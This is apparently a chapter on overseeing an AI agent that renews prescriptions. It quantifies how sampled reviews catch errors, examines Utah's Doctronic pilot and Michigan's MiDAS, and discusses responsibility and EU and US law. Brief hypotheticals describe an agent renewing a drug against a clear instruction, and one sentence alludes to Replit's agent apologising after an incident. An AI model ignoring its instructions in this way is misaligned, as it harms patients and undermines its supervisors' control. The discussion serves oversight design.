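A missing source of records, such as hospital letters, causes more harm when an agent decides every case. If ten people shared the renewal work, one of them might phone the hospital or remember a patient's stay there, which would protect at least that patient. When the agent decides alone, nobody else comes across the gap, so the supervisor has to find it from the agent's results.

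### One fault, many patients

When several pharmacists share a queue, one who misremembers a rule misapplies it only to the requests they handle, and somebody may notice that colleagues decide similar requests differently. An agent that decides every request uses the same model and instructions each time, so a mistaken rule affects every patient it applies to. The wrong decisions are also consistent, so comparing them with one another would not reveal the mistake.

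Suppose the renewal queue receives 12 requests a day for a rarely prescribed drug, which patients may take only if they have had a particular blood count within the past month, but the agent accepts any recent blood test. Six of the patients have had the required test, so the agent correctly renews their prescriptions by luck. It wrongly renews the other six. If these six errors replace the scattered errors assumed so far, the agent's overall error rate is still 1%, but its error rate for patients on this drug is 50%.

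A fault can also develop slowly. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes "silent failure", in which a medical AI system keeps operating within its normal range but becomes less useful because the patients, the data or the clinic's routines have changed. The paper calls this decline "model drift". Drift can also mean a pattern the supervisor would reject. A model can follow its instructions badly without any such pattern, but both kinds of drift are hard to see in single cases. Yang and colleagues argue that reporting systems built around separate incidents are poorly suited to gradual decline. They want minimum standards for how often to measure performance, with separate figures for different groups of patients and a fixed response when performance falls.

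Even regular measurement is slow to detect a small decline in accuracy. If a pharmacist read 600 randomly chosen decisions a month and recognised every error, they would find six errors on average from an agent with a 1% error rate. An alarm set to go off at 12 errors would do so by chance in about one month in 50. But if the true error rate had doubled to 2%, the alarm would still fail to go off in nearly half of all months.

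### What a daily check finds

The pharmacist cannot read 600 decisions a day but could read 30, which would take an hour and a half at three minutes each. Suppose that software gives each decision an independent 5% chance of selection, and the pharmacist reads the selected ones at the end of the day, after the renewals have gone out. Suppose also that the pharmacist recognises every error and that the agent makes no errors apart from the six on the rare drug. The chance that a day's check includes at least one of them is:

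*1 − 0.95⁶ = 26.5%*

On average, the pharmacist finds the first error after 1 ÷ 0.265, or about 3.8 days. By then the agent has sent about 23 wrong renewals. About one in five faults would go undetected for a full working week.

If the pharmacist instead checked three of the 12 requests for the rare drug each day, the chance of finding only correct decisions would be:

*6/12 × 5/11 × 4/10 = 9.1%*

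The check would therefore have a 91% chance of finding an error on the first day, and the agent would send about seven wrong renewals before the error was found. The check would take nine minutes instead of an hour and a half.

The pharmacist doesn't know in advance which drug to check. If the 600 requests fell into 50 groups of 12, reading three from every group would take seven and a half hours a day. With 30 reviews a day, the pharmacist could cover ten groups and return to each one every fifth day. The fault would then cause about 21 wrong renewals on average, only slightly fewer than with the random check. The rotation mainly reduces long delays in finding a fault, since the chance that one survives a working week falls from 21% to 9%.

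Most of the benefit of targeting therefore comes from knowing where a fault is likely. Good candidates are drugs the network has just added, drugs with unusual safety tests, and drugs whose instructions have recently changed. After such a change, the pharmacist could hold the first day's 12 renewals and read them all in 36 minutes, before any patient received the drug. Some checks should remain random, to cover faults nobody suspected.

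All these figures assume a perfect reviewer. The table instead uses the two catch rates from the experiments on approval prompts, about 60% and 13.6%.

| Reviewer's catch rate | Random 5%: chance of finding an error each day | Random 5%: wrong renewals sent by then | Three of the 12: chance each day | Three of the 12: wrong renewals sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 26.5% | 23 | 91% | 7 |
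| 60% | 16.7% | 36 | 67% | 9 |
| 13.6% | 4.0% | 150 | 19% | 31 |

The figures in the lower rows are still optimistic because they are based on the reviewer having an independent chance of noticing each error. A pharmacist who doesn't know that the drug requires a particular blood count will miss all six errors every day, however many of them the software selects for review. A short checklist for each drug, or a second reviewer who hasn't seen the first one's answer, would help more than a larger sample.

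A pharmacist who finds one error may also miss the fault that caused it. If the pharmacist mistook the first wrong renewal for an isolated slip, they would correct it for one patient, and the agent would make six more such errors the next day. Reading the other 11 requests for the same drug would take 33 minutes and reveal the pattern.

### Wrong refusals and the lost comparison

Suppose instead that the agent wrongly refused renewals to six patients a day. A pharmacist may question a wrong renewal but would never see a wrong refusal, and the patient usually cannot tell whether the refusal was correct. Some patients will complain or find another doctor, while others will stop taking the drug. If one of them has a stroke three months later, the hospital has little reason to connect it with the refusal.

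A check that covers only the renewals will never find these errors. The network could sample refusals separately, which would take little work because there are far fewer of them. If six of the day's 30 refusals were wrong, a reviewer who read three at random would find at least one error about half the time. The network could also phone a few refused patients some weeks later to ask whether they obtained the drug elsewhere.

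Once the agent decides every request, the network no longer has people's decisions to compare with the agent's. A chart would immediately show refusals rising from 30 a day to 60, but not whether the agent had changed or the patients had, perhaps because a laboratory had closed. To find out, somebody has to decide some of the same cases without seeing the agent's answers. The pharmacist decides ten requests a day to stay in practice, and those could serve this purpose too. A stored set of old cases is a weaker substitute because the right answers change when medical guidelines do.

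### Utah's renewal pilot

Utah's agreement with Doctronic, which the state announced in January 2026, is the closest real counterpart to the renewal queue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, although it is titled a draft. The agreement runs for 12 months, and the state can extend it once for up to another 12.

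The agreement lists 192 drugs in nine classes, from vitamin E and melatonin to the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, where a mistake can be fatal. It excludes controlled substances but includes ordinary painkillers such as ibuprofen, although Becker's Hospital Review reported that pain drugs were excluded. The state has since shortened the list, by one drug according to State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, and by two according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026).

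A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The system then looks for a more recent prescription in Surescripts, an electronic prescribing network, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent laboratory tests. If it judges the renewal appropriate, it can authorise a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply. It must escalate cases that are too complex or contain conflicting information, and patients and pharmacists can also ask for a physician.

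Physicians do less review at each stage. The company Nolla Health has a newer Utah pilot for prescribing acne creams and gels, with a similar design but smaller numbers.

| Stage | Doctronic's renewals | Nolla's acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Physician reviews each one before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| Physician reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly |
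| Physician reviews a sample | 5–10% a month | At least 10% a month |

The first stage requires at least 250 renewals in each of the nine drug classes, or 2,250 in all, according to Deseret News (2026).

Even reviewing 250 renewals per class may not expose a fault in how the system handles a rarely requested drug. If a drug accounts for 1% of its class's requests and the system gets half of those wrong, 250 reviews will include none of these errors about 29% of the time. The second stage is much more likely to reveal the fault, but only after the patients have received their drugs.

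Monthly sampling also delays discovery. If the renewal queue's rare-drug fault began on the first of 20 working days, the agent would send 120 wrong renewals before the month's review. A 5% sample would almost certainly include at least one of them, but if the pharmacist had spread the same number of checks over the month, she would have found the fault sooner and protected more patients. Doctronic's volume is much lower, so a 5% sample is likely to miss rare errors. The pilot averaged about 257 requests a month, so the sample would contain about 13 cases. If the agent made two errors a month on a rare drug, the sample would miss both nine times out of ten.

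### What the pilot has found

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the state's data for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the remaining 9%. They considered 31% of the escalations overcautious. For every 100 requests, a system working alone would have sent six or seven renewals that a physician would have held and escalated about nine that it could have renewed.

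A physician may want more information without having found an error. But the physicians judged each case from what the AI had gathered, so they could easily have missed something it failed to ask about. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own, and the sample was small, as Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out. According to the state's slides, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fairer standard than perfect agreement, though two physicians may agree only because both lack the same information, such as a blood test result.

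Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports later figures, which Doctronic gave the state and local journalists obtained. From January through September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. In 13 of the renewals that outside clinicians reviewed, two physicians disagreed with the AI and raised a safety concern. If the AI completed all 13, they made up more than 2% of its completed renewals.

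The company reports 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events. Even if no harm went unnoticed, zero events in 600 renewals are consistent with a true rate as high as 0.5%, which could mean three harmed patients a day in the renewal queue. The figures also don't show what happened to the patients behind the other 1,700 or so requests. Some may have given up partway or obtained the drug from a physician, and others may have gone without it.

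These results mostly come from a system that needed physicians' approval. In July, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that physicians were still reviewing every renewal and that the company expected to move to full automation soon. The early evidence therefore shows how often physicians agreed with the AI's recommendations, but not how many errors would reach patients without that review.

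### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program in April. It had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. In its letter, the board argues that each renewal requires a new review of doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without one may spend years on outdated treatment.

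The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a physician was reviewing every decision, that the system had to be shown to be safe in each phase before entering the next, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot. These points answered the fear of immediate harm but not the board's objection to the later phases, when most patients would receive a renewal that no physician had considered.

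Other critics doubt that the system has enough information to escalate the right cases. Nonalgorithmic quotes researchers who note in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that public documents do not show that the system has access to laboratory results or physicians' notes. They write that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see." Levothyroxine, a thyroid drug, is one of several drugs on the list that require blood tests for safe use. A patient may report having had the test without knowing that the result was abnormal.

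The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) compares access to full records with the information that prescribers ordinarily have when they renew a drug. The comparison is reasonable, but it makes current practice the standard, including its gaps. The state's slides later listed better use of electronic records and outside validation of the company's data among the improvements to the pilot.

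Michelle Mello, a Stanford health-law scholar cited by TechTarget, warns of "scope creep", in which a company significantly changes an accepted system without the original level of scrutiny. When an agent decides every case in a queue, a new version of its model can change all the decisions at once, so a cautious regulator would return an updated system to an earlier stage of review.

Utah's newer pilots answer some of these criticisms. FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* describes a second renewal service, from August AI, with about 148 drugs ranked by risk. The service will start with the safer drugs, and outside evaluators will assess it. According to HealthDay, August AI needs the state's written approval before it reduces human oversight, and a physician chosen by the licensing board will oversee the reviews of Nolla's prescriptions.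 Reviewers can also use the risk ranking to decide where to concentrate their checks, which a single percentage for all renewals does not help them do.

### Michigan's MiDAS

An earlier automated queue did far more damage. In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to look for fraud by people who had received unemployment benefits. In many cases, the system also made the finding of fraud. MiDAS was rule-based software, not an AI agent, and had no language model to interpret cases.

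*Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court decision in one of the lawsuits over MiDAS, describes how the system worked. It compared what claimants had reported with their employers' wage records. One rule spread a person's earnings evenly over the quarter, so someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a 13-week quarter, then lost the job and claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks on benefits. When MiDAS found a mismatch, it sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. If no answer arrived within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud.

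Many people never saw the questionnaire, because it went to an online account they had stopped using when their benefits ended. The agency then demanded the benefits back with interest, plus penalties of up to four times the amount. It took money from wages and tax refunds, sometimes before people knew they had been accused, and some claimants went bankrupt.

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in 2015. It later reviewed 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made without human involvement and concluded that 93% were wrong. A wider review, completed in 2017, found errors in 85% of about 40,000 automatic findings and in 44% of about 22,600 others in which staff had taken some part. In total, about 44,000 findings were wrong, though the number of people wrongly accused may be somewhat lower because one person could receive several findings.

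A federal lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2017, and the state refunded about $21 million. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for due process violations. A court approved a $20 million settlement of that case in January 2024, more than eight years after the automatic findings had stopped.

In Michigan, a small sample would have been enough to reveal the problem. With 85% of automatic findings wrong, a competent person who read three at random would have had a 99.7% chance of seeing a wrong one. But someone had to read them, recognise the error and have the authority to stop the system. Staff involvement alone was not enough, since findings that involved staff still had a 44% error rate.

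Treating silence as an answer is dangerous here too. An agent that renews prescriptions might message a patient to ask about side effects and refuse the renewal if no reply came within two days. Patients who had changed their telephone number would lose their treatment, and the log would show each refusal as correct under the rule. When a patient doesn't reply, the agent should try again or refer the case to a person, at least for drugs that are dangerous to stop.

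The earnings rule also shows how a plausible shortcut can cause errors in many cases. Once somebody finds the fault in a fixed rule, a programmer can search for every case that met the faulty condition. This is harder with a language model, which may accept the wrong blood test for one patient and reject it for another whose record is worded differently. Finding everyone affected would then mean rereading all the requests for that drug, or rerunning them through a corrected agent and examining the decisions that differ.

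### The case for letting the agent decide

Utah's critics and Michigan's record don't show that a queue would be safe if humans decided the cases. In the proposal attached to the Utah agreement, Doctronic argues that clinicians often renew prescriptions without contacting the patient, or by working through a standard list of questions. Busy physicians may do this even if the licensing board is right about what they ought to do at each renewal. In that case, an agent that asks every patient about side effects would improve on many actual renewals but still fall short of a good appointment.

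Delay also harms patients. According to the same proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Suppose human reviewers took two days to answer each request and 2% of patients ran out of medicine while they waited. Twelve patients a day would miss doses, twice as many as the renewal agent's errors affect. The comparison also depends on severity, since missing two days of a cholesterol drug does far less harm than continuing a drug that has become dangerous.

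An agent's consistency makes its faults more widespread but also easier to repair. When the pharmacist corrects the instruction about blood counts, every later request can benefit, whereas a clinic with ten prescribers would have to make sure all ten learned and remembered the rule. The agent can also record the reason for each decision, as Utah's agreement requires of Doctronic. Busy people rarely write down why they approved a routine renewal, so their repeated errors may be harder to find than an agent's.

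An agent with a lower average error rate can still make some patients less safe. If people got 2% of the 600 requests wrong, they would make 12 errors a day, and replacing them with the agent would halve that number. But for patients on the rare drug, the chance of a wrong decision would rise from 2% to 50%. The network should compare people and the agent separately for each group of drugs, and could leave decisions to people in the groups where they do better.

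Evidence of the benefits is still thin. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported anecdotes about round-the-clock service, help in several languages and more thorough medical histories, but no robust data on benefits. One of Doctronic's founders called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. The company's main supporting evidence at the time was a 99.2% match between its AI's treatment plans and clinicians' plans in 500 urgent-care cases. Those cases were not prescription renewals, and a match with a clinician's plan does not prove the plan was right.

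A clinic network could make a better comparison before it hands over the queue. Its pharmacists and the agent would separately decide the same past requests. A panel that did not know who had made each decision would then judge the cases where they differed and a sample of those where they agreed. Telling a 1% error rate from a 2% rate would take roughly 2,300 decisions from each side if the two sets of cases were independent, and fewer if both sides decided the same cases. The renewal queue receives that many requests in four days, but a drug with 12 requests a day would take most of a year. For rarely requested drugs, the network would therefore have to start collecting human decisions long before the agent took over.

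## Who answers for the agent's decisions

Suppose the renewal agent sends a blood thinner to a patient whose hospital stopped the drug last week because of a stomach bleed. The patient takes the tablets and bleeds again. The pharmacist never saw the request and could not have picked it out from the 599 others that day. The provider built the agent but neither chose to use it in this clinic nor wrote the clinic's instructions. The agent made the decision and can generate an apology, as Replit's agent did, but it has no licence that can be revoked and no money to compensate the patient.

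People normally hold someone responsible for a harm only if that person had some control over it and could have known that it might happen. Delegating decisions to an agent reduces both control and foresight. If an agent's decision seriously harms a patient and nobody had enough of either, no one seems properly responsible. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

### Blame falls on the nearest person

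Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, people often blame the human operator, even one who had little control over the system. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a "moral crumple zone", the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and pilots who had mostly monitored automated flight had to fly by hand. One of them pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. The controls gave neither pilot any physical sign of what the other was doing. Airbus knew these sensors could ice over and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft. French investigators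 listed the aircraft's feedback and the crew's training among the causes, while American news reports focused on the pilots.

Elish attributes part of the problem to the rules for certifying autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so anything that goes wrong afterwards looks like the pilot's error. A clinic's contract could have the same effect if it counts the agent as working correctly whenever it hands over a doubtful case. A pharmacist who received 100 such cases in an hour and made a mistake would then appear to be the only one at fault.

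The pharmacist's position is most like that of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and its self-driving mode disabled Volvo's built-in automatic braking. Within days, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault and did not rule out charges against the driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. The driver had been looking down before the crash, and the Air France pilots had also made mistakes. Elish objects that focusing on such mistakes hides the role of the people who designed and managed the system.

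Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated no dose. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first one, and by then months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. Elish infers that crumple zones tend to form soon after a well-publicised accident, and notes that the Therac-25's operators could not have known about the malfunction. A pharmacist with a dashboard and a stop button would appear to have had a chance to prevent the harm, even if the dashboard did not show it.

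Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they do not show how often it happens. Some evidence suggests that people may blame the machine instead. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants read about an AI system and a person. One told the other to make money, and the other independently decided to hack bank accounts to do it. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. If the public similarly blamed the renewal agent, the pharmacist would escape unfair blame, but the patient would still have nobody to ask for an explanation.

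### Meaningful human control

One response is to design systems so that the gap does not arise. The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomous weapons (recounted in Liu and Xu, 2025, *Human-controllable AI*). *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed it into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing.

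Baum and colleagues base their case for written reasons on tracking, which means that the system's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts changed. A system can get good results without meeting this condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that separated wolves from huskies correctly by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A renewal agent that accepted any recent blood test in place of the required one would also be right about some patients by accident.

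Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system is in a position to understand what the system can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for the crash, because responsibility traces back to the earlier decision to drink and drive.

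The same person has to meet both requirements. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to military commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The clinic could easily end up in this position. The provider's engineers might know the agent cannot read scanned letters and assume that a pharmacist checks them, while the pharmacist accepts responsibility for the queue but believes the agent reads everything.

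Neither condition requires a person to decide each case, so supervised autonomy can in principle satisfy both. Users have a duty to check that the system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make that check possible. For the clinic network, this would mean finding out, before the agent starts work, which documents it can read. A system under meaningful control can still be bad. An agent that faithfully carried out a manager's plan to save money by refusing expensive drugs could meet both conditions.

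The theory is also hard to use as a standard. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control has no universally accepted definition and remains mainly an academic idea. The review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* found that tracing and tracking were among the conditions writers named most often, but that writers did not agree on which conditions were essential. The two conditions also do not settle what the pharmacist owes the patient if everyone was careful and harm still occurred.

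### Owing an account without being at fault

Baum and colleagues answer this question with "strict moral answerability", an idea that one of them, Maximilian Kiener, had developed earlier. Under this idea, a person can owe an explanation for a harm without having done anything wrong. Others may demand reasons from anyone who is answerable, but blame follows only if the reasons are not good enough. "Strict" has the same meaning as in law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence.

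The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be wrong to blame the driver, but strange if he walked away like any other witness. He owes the parents at least an account of what happened.

Baum and colleagues start from the obligations that come with a role. A driver must guard against collisions, and a pharmacist against supplying drugs unsafely. When an agent does the work, the supervisor meets this obligation by writing adequate instructions, inspecting the results and revising the instructions. Following the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, they hold that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had to guard against beforehand. The patient can therefore ask whether the instructions and inspections were good enough for a pharmacist's role, and the pharmacist can't answer by saying they never saw the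 request.

The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had an opportunity to respond to the reasons against what they did, and they have no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Kiener replies that there are two kinds of opportunity. The pharmacist had no chance to stop this particular renewal, but did have an earlier chance to take precautions against dangerous renewals in general, and taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against causing harm.

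This reply is persuasive only if the pharmacist had a real chance to take precautions earlier. A pharmacist who could not edit the instructions, choose which decisions to inspect or halt the queue had little chance. Baum and colleagues leave institutions out of their theory, but its logic suggests that each person in a clinic network should answer for the precautions they could take. The pharmacist would answer for the clinical content of the instructions, and the managers for assigning one person to 600 decisions a day. Otherwise, strict answerability could make the pharmacist another crumple zone, blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

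The right to demand an account belongs to the people whose interests the instructions were meant to protect, in this case the patient. The patient keeps that right even if nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did. The pharmacist can reply, for example, by showing that the decision was right, that the harm fell outside the role, or that the renewal did not cause it. The pharmacist could also admit that the decision was wrong but explain why blame would be unfair. If none of these replies is true, the pharmacist owes the patient an acknowledgement or apology.

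### One harmful renewal, three explanations

Baum and colleagues distinguish cases by what went wrong before the harm. The table applies them to the blood thinner.

| | What happened | Who must answer | Whether blame follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate instructions | The agent asked about recent hospital stays, but the patient did not mention one and the hospital never sent its letter | The pharmacist | No, because the precautions were reasonable |
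| Negligent instructions | The pharmacist knew that hospital letters went to an inbox the agent could not read, and did nothing about it | The pharmacist | Yes, unless the pharmacist has a good excuse |
| Failure of the system | The instructions told the agent to hold any renewal after a hospital stopped the drug. The agent had the letter and renewed anyway | The provider | Only if the provider was careless |

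Overseers are responsible for careless inspection just as they are for negligent instructions. If the pharmacist had never opened a monthly table that showed several renewals of drugs hospitals had stopped, good instructions would not excuse the pharmacist.

The first two cases can be hard to tell apart. If the instructions had not told the agent to ask about hospital stays, some pharmacists would call the omission negligent and others bad luck. The omission is easier to judge after the first harm, because a pharmacist who learns of the bleed and leaves the instructions unchanged has a much weaker excuse when a second patient bleeds.

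More than one party may have to answer for the same bleed. If the agent ignored a clear instruction, the provider must explain why, but the pharmacist must still explain to the patient what precautions the clinic took. Baum and colleagues insist that each party's obligation is a full one, whatever the other owes. On this view, the difficulty with AI agents is more a surplus of responsible people than a shortage, and someone has to settle who must answer first. Otherwise, the clinic and the provider could pass a patient back and forth for months.

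Giving an account of a decision does not pay for the patient's treatment. Baum and colleagues leave compensation to the law, which may assign a party either blame or a duty to pay without the other.

### Luck, and oversight for show

Suppose the pharmacists at two clinics adopt the same careful instructions for their AI agents, and the instructions omit a rare interaction between two drugs. A patient at the first clinic takes both drugs and is harmed, while no patient at the second ever takes both. The pharmacists acted identically, but only one has to face an injured patient, an example of what philosophers call moral luck.

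Baum and colleagues accept that their account shifts the role of luck without removing it. Luck now affects whether the instructions covered the cases that arrived, rather than whether the agent decided one case well. They argue that this is fair because bad luck alone does not make the pharmacist blameworthy. The pharmacist at the first clinic can explain that the interaction was too rare for a careful person to have listed.

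That defence is hard to judge fairly in hindsight, since almost any omission looks obvious once it has hurt someone. An investigator who knew the outcome might wrongly judge the first pharmacist careless. One safeguard would be to give several independent pharmacists the instructions as they stood before the harm, without telling them what happened, and ask what they would have added.

Strict answerability gives Baum and colleagues another reply to the worry that oversight may be only for show. Token oversight does not meet the obligation, and a supervisor remains answerable however complete the paperwork is. The reply is sound in principle, but a patient cannot easily tell from a file of instructions and inspection dates whether the oversight was real.

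The network could apply the tracking condition by rerunning 200 old requests with one instruction removed, choosing requests where that instruction ought to matter. If none of the agent's decisions changed, the instruction probably had no effect. The network could test inspection by adding a false pattern to a monthly table and seeing whether the pharmacist reported it.

### How a lack of choice affects responsibility

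In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested whether supervisors feel less responsible when software narrows their choices. Each of 274 participants watched ten 40-second videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. The screen always showed six actions. Depending on the group, a simulated AI system left all six available or greyed out unsuitable ones until four, two or one remained. After each video, participants had up to seven seconds to choose an available action or reject them all.

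The system never removed the right action when there was one. But in the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, so that all participants experienced at least one. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

People with only one action felt less responsible than each of the other groups. They also felt less able to have prevented the crash and less sure that they understood it. Having two, four or six actions made no reliable difference to how responsible people felt. The groups also did not differ reliably in how responsible they held the system's developer. The paper's abstract reports no change in how responsible people held the AI system itself, but its results include a significant difference between the groups with one action and six.

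Choice may not explain the whole effect. The group with one action also made the most accurate decisions in the first nine flights, so its members had crashed fewer drones when they answered the question. They may have felt less responsible partly because they had done less damage. The participants were not trained drone supervisors, and no real drone or person was at risk.

No available action could have prevented the crash on the tenth flight, but people who had several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than those who had one. Feeling responsible is therefore a poor measure of control. Faas and colleagues warn that designers might exploit this by offering "pseudo-choices". For example, a clinic could give the pharmacist a choice between "approve" and "approve with a note", and the pharmacist might then feel responsible for renewals that neither button could stop.

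The experiment also showed a conflict between safety and responsibility. Restricting the actions improved accuracy only when it left a single option. If software can reliably identify the one right action, a person who merely confirms it adds little safety and may still take the blame. The clinic would do better to let the software act and give the pharmacist meaningful control, such as setting the instructions or halting the queue.

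### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act covers agents because they meet its definition of an AI system, as Nannini and colleagues explain, but its main human oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. The earlier date applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The later date applies to AI in regulated products, which include many medical devices. A renewal agent could fall into the second group, depending on what its manufacturer intends it to do.

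Article 14 requires providers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much.

Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions for use, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. That last duty could protect the pharmacist as well as the patient, because a network that gave its only pharmacist 600 decisions to check and no power to stop the agent would probably be in breach itself.

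Lawyers disagree about whether Article 26 requires deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers specify. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that providers must specify these measures but that deployers have no clear duty to implement them. Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, a guide for hospitals, treat following the provider's instructions as a firm duty, and those instructions could include oversight measures. The Act also mentions the deployer's freedom to organise its resources for "implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider", which suggests that its drafters expected deployers to implement them. A breach of the high-risk duties can cost a hospital up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

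Baum and colleagues argue that pre-instruction can help satisfy Article 14. They connect the Act's requirements with their three demands of an agent's software. Records that a person can compare with the instructions help the supervisor monitor the agent, and instructions written as reasons help the supervisor interpret what it does. The power to revise the instructions, together with hard limits and escalation, helps the supervisor override or stop the agent. Writing the instructions could be part of the deployer's duty under Article 26.

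The argument supports using pre-instruction alongside real-time oversight, not in place of it. The pharmacist still needs a working stop control, because revising the instructions on Friday does not stop a harmful renewal on Thursday. Baum and colleagues also do not connect their demands to the requirement about over-reliance, the one that approval fatigue most directly threatens. Good instructions might even increase over-reliance by giving the pharmacist more reason to trust the agent.

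Writing detailed instructions might also carry a legal risk. Under Article 25, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. Baum and colleagues consider it an open question whether a clinic's own instructions could count as such a modification. If they did, a careful clinic could have heavier duties than one that accepted the default settings.

A provider that builds an agent on another company's model may be unable to explain why the agent ignored an instruction without information that only the model's developer has. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act does not require developers to disclose enough detail for this kind of oversight. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes in ways nobody can trace.

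### When a person must decide

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a patient a necessary drug would probably qualify. There are exceptions for contracts, decisions authorised by law and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, state their case and contest the decision. The conditions are stricter for health data, so a European clinic would generally need the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

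A decision falls outside Article 22 if a person had a real part in that individual decision, and pre-instruction alone does not meet this condition. People write the rules for every automated system, and a decision that software makes under those rules can still be fully automated.

In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a person whom a lender then refused a loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. Under that interpretation, an applicant could be left without an explanation, because the lender would not know how the score had arisen and the agency would not have to explain it.

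The judgment makes it risky for a clinic to assume that a pharmacist's approval turns the agent's recommendation into a human decision. The parallel is not exact, because the case involved two separate organisations. But if the pharmacist approved nearly every recommendation within seconds, a court might well find that the agent had decided. Planting known errors in the recommendations and recording how many the pharmacists caught would give a clinic better evidence of real review than a record of their approvals.

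California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health plans and insurers from letting software deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may decide whether care is medically necessary.

SB 1120 regulates insurers, so it would not cover the clinic network's own renewals, but the network could adopt the same rule. The pharmacist would need an hour and a half a day to decide the 30 daily refusals, a modest amount of time to ensure that a human decides every refusal. The rule would not have helped the patient with the stomach bleed, whose renewal was approved. It suits insurance because an insurer can save money by refusing care, but a renewal agent can do as much harm by approving a drug as by refusing it.

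### Records that make an appeal possible

A patient cannot contest a decision without knowing how the clinic reached it. The AI Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to a clear explanation of the system's role, but only for the uses it lists. A renewal agent that is high-risk only because it is a medical device could fall outside that right. The network should therefore keep the records needed to explain a decision, whether or not the Act requires an explanation.

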